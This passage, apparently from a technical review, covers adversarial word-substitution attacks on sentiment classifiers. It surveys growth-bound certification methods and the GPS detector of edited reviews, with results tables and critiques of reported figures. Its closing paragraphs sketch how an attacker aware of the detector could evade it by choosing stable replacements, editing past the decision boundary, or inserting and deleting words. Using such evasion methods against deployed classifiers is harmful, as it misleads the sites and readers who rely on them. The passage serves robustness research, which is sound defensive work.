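where F_i is the output and δ is the change in the input. Unlike a first-order estimate, the growth bound uses the steepest slope anywhere and therefore holds for a step of any size. In the example, the limits are the weights 2, 1, 1 and 1. Replacing "good" with "decent" changes the first word's numbers by 0.6 and 0.1, so z can fall by at most 2 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3, from 1.5 to 0.2. The actual value is 0.4.

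Training minimises the sum of all the entries in M along with the ordinary loss, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes. Each epoch took 25 seconds with this method for the LSTM on IMDB, compared with almost 5 minutes with interval bound propagation.

A later version also limits the second derivatives. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty for these limits, T, and extend the bound to

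|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j||δ_k|

They describe this bound as tighter than the first, but it can't be, because the first term on the right is already a valid limit and the second term can only add to it. Any benefit must come from the extra penalty during training.

The table gives accuracy on IMDB, first for the convolutional network and then for the bidirectional LSTM. One attack replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, and the other uses related words from HowNet.

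| Training method | No attack | WordNet attack | HowNet attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7%, 89.1% | 0.6%, 0.2% | 1.4%, 0.3% |
| Interval bound propagation | 81.7%, 77.6% | 75.9%, 67.5% | 75.9%, 67.6% |
| Growth bound (2025) | 90.2%, 89.6% | 76.3%, 76.8% | 84.3%, 84.3% |
| Growth bound with second derivatives (2026) | 79.4%, 88.4% | 80.3%, 86.1% | 92.3%, 92.4% |

The 2025 growth bound made classifiers more resistant to both attacks without lowering their accuracy on ordinary reviews. It was less effective on S4, a newer type of network for long sequences, which was only 43 to 53% accurate under three attacks.

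The last row of the table looks better than it is. The convolutional network apparently did better under attack than without one, but only because Bouri and colleagues attacked reviews that it had already labelled correctly. The other rows probably count all the sampled reviews. If the last row did too, the LSTM's accuracy under the WordNet attack would be 0.861 × 88.4%, or about 76%, no better than with the 2025 method. The convolutional network's accuracy would be about 64%, well below its predecessor's 76.3%.

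None of the percentages in the table measures the share of reviews for which robustness was proved. Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% as "certified robust accuracy", but their results list the same number as accuracy under the HowNet attack. A failed attack doesn't prove that every other attack would fail. For the LSTM, they also compute the matrix only for the last step in each reading direction. Most of the review reaches that step through the network's memory, so limiting the last step alone doesn't limit the effect of replacing an earlier word.

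They also combined the method with BERT, using BERT's output in place of ordinary embeddings. Under Jin and colleagues' attack, the combined model classified 90.6% of a sample of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT. However, the bound doesn't limit how much replacing a word can change BERT's own output.

### What a guarantee leaves out

Even a complete proof covers only the words on the owner's list, and Bouri and Saoud point out that attackers do not have to use that list. The growth bound applies to any replacement, but a word with a distant embedding makes δ so large that the bound is usually too loose to guarantee the label. A longer list is not always better, because if it includes "bad" as a neighbour of "good", the classifier must keep its label when the opinion reverses.

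Neither growth-bound method covers insertion or deletion, because both compare two inputs of the same length, number by number, and adding or removing a word shifts everything after it. An attacker who knows about either defence could therefore keep every original word and insert a clause like the one about an "awesome and amazing" design. Bouri and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work.

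An earlier method, Abstractive Recursive Certification, represents the permitted edits as programmed transformations of the text instead of a fixed list of synonyms. According to Bouri and Saoud, it becomes much less effective when more than two words change.

### Detecting edited reviews

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and tries to recognise edited texts. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, which first appeared in 2025 and then at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses the gradient for this purpose. Its premise is that adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two labels, where a small change has a large effect. The detector works as follows:

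1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the label that the classifier has assigned, since the correct label is unknown, and rank the words by gradient norm.
2. Average the classifier's final vectors for all the word pieces, which gives one vector for the whole text.
3. Mask one of the 20 highest-ranked words, compute the text's vector again, and record 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Restore the word and do the same for the next one.
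4. Pass the results and the gradient scores, in the order of the words, to a small bidirectional LSTM that labels the text as edited or untouched.

In one example, an attack changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" moves the vector by 0.028, while masking "awful" in the original moves it by 0.014. The averages over many texts are also 0.028 for edited texts and 0.014 for untouched ones.

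The table compares the detector's accuracy for three ways of choosing the 20 words and for two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT). The attention ranking combines the attention weights from all the classifier's layers. BERT-Attack replaces words with suggestions from BERT.

| Reviews and attack | Gradient | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Jin and colleagues | 91.9%, 85.9% | 84.6%, 75.7% | 84.6%, 73.1% |
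| IMDB, BERT-Attack | 84.5%, 75.5% | 75.5%, 62.1% | 74.1%, 60.6% |
| IMDB, misspellings | 95.8%, 96.8% | 93.5%, 93.0% | 93.6%, 92.9% |
| Yelp, Jin and colleagues | 89.9%, 91.7% | 78.3%, 77.3% | 77.4%, 77.1% |
| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 83.6%, 87.0% | 71.4%, 80.4% | 69.4%, 77.2% |
| Yelp, misspellings | 92.7%, 93.1% | 77.1%, 81.5% | 78.1%, 79.3% |

The gradient ranking beat both attention and random selection in every row, while attention was hardly better than random selection. The comparison slightly favours the gradient, because the random version gives all 20 words the same score, which gives the detector less information. Masking random words also moved the vectors of edited texts almost twice as far as those of untouched ones, so an attack seems to make the whole text less stable, not just the words that the attacker changed.

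Another detector, which measures how steeply the loss rises near the input, did better than the gradient-based detector against BERT-Attack on both collections, with accuracies between 79.7% and 91.0%. The gradient-based detector also depends on its training examples. After training on misspellings, it had an F1 score of 0.94 on new misspellings but only 0.65 on BERT-Attack. (F1 combines the share of edited texts that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct; 1 is perfect.) Training on one review collection and testing on the other lowered the score much less, to between 0.86 and 0.88.

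The classifier's accuracy doesn't change, but the detector will reject some honest reviews. Half the texts in the experiments contained edits, but the share on a real website would be far smaller. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 reviews contain edits and that the detector correctly identifies 90% of each kind. It would flag 9 edited reviews and 99 honest ones, so more than 90% of the flagged reviews would be honest.

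Masking 20 words takes 20 extra runs of the classifier per review, but masking only five gives the detector over 98% of the performance it reaches with 50. According to the extended version, choosing the words at random instead of by gradient would save only 25 to 30% of the computing time.

Neither version reports a test against an attacker who knows about the detector. With white-box access, such an attacker could compute the same masking scores and, among the replacements that change the label, choose one that leaves the text stable. The attacker could also keep editing after the label changes. Many attacks stop as soon as the classifier predicts the wrong label, which leaves the text near the decision boundary. Further edits could move it to a more stable region, but they would change more words. Deletion and insertion might also evade the detector, because its training examples contain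 only replaced and misspelled words, and a deleted word is no longer there to mask.
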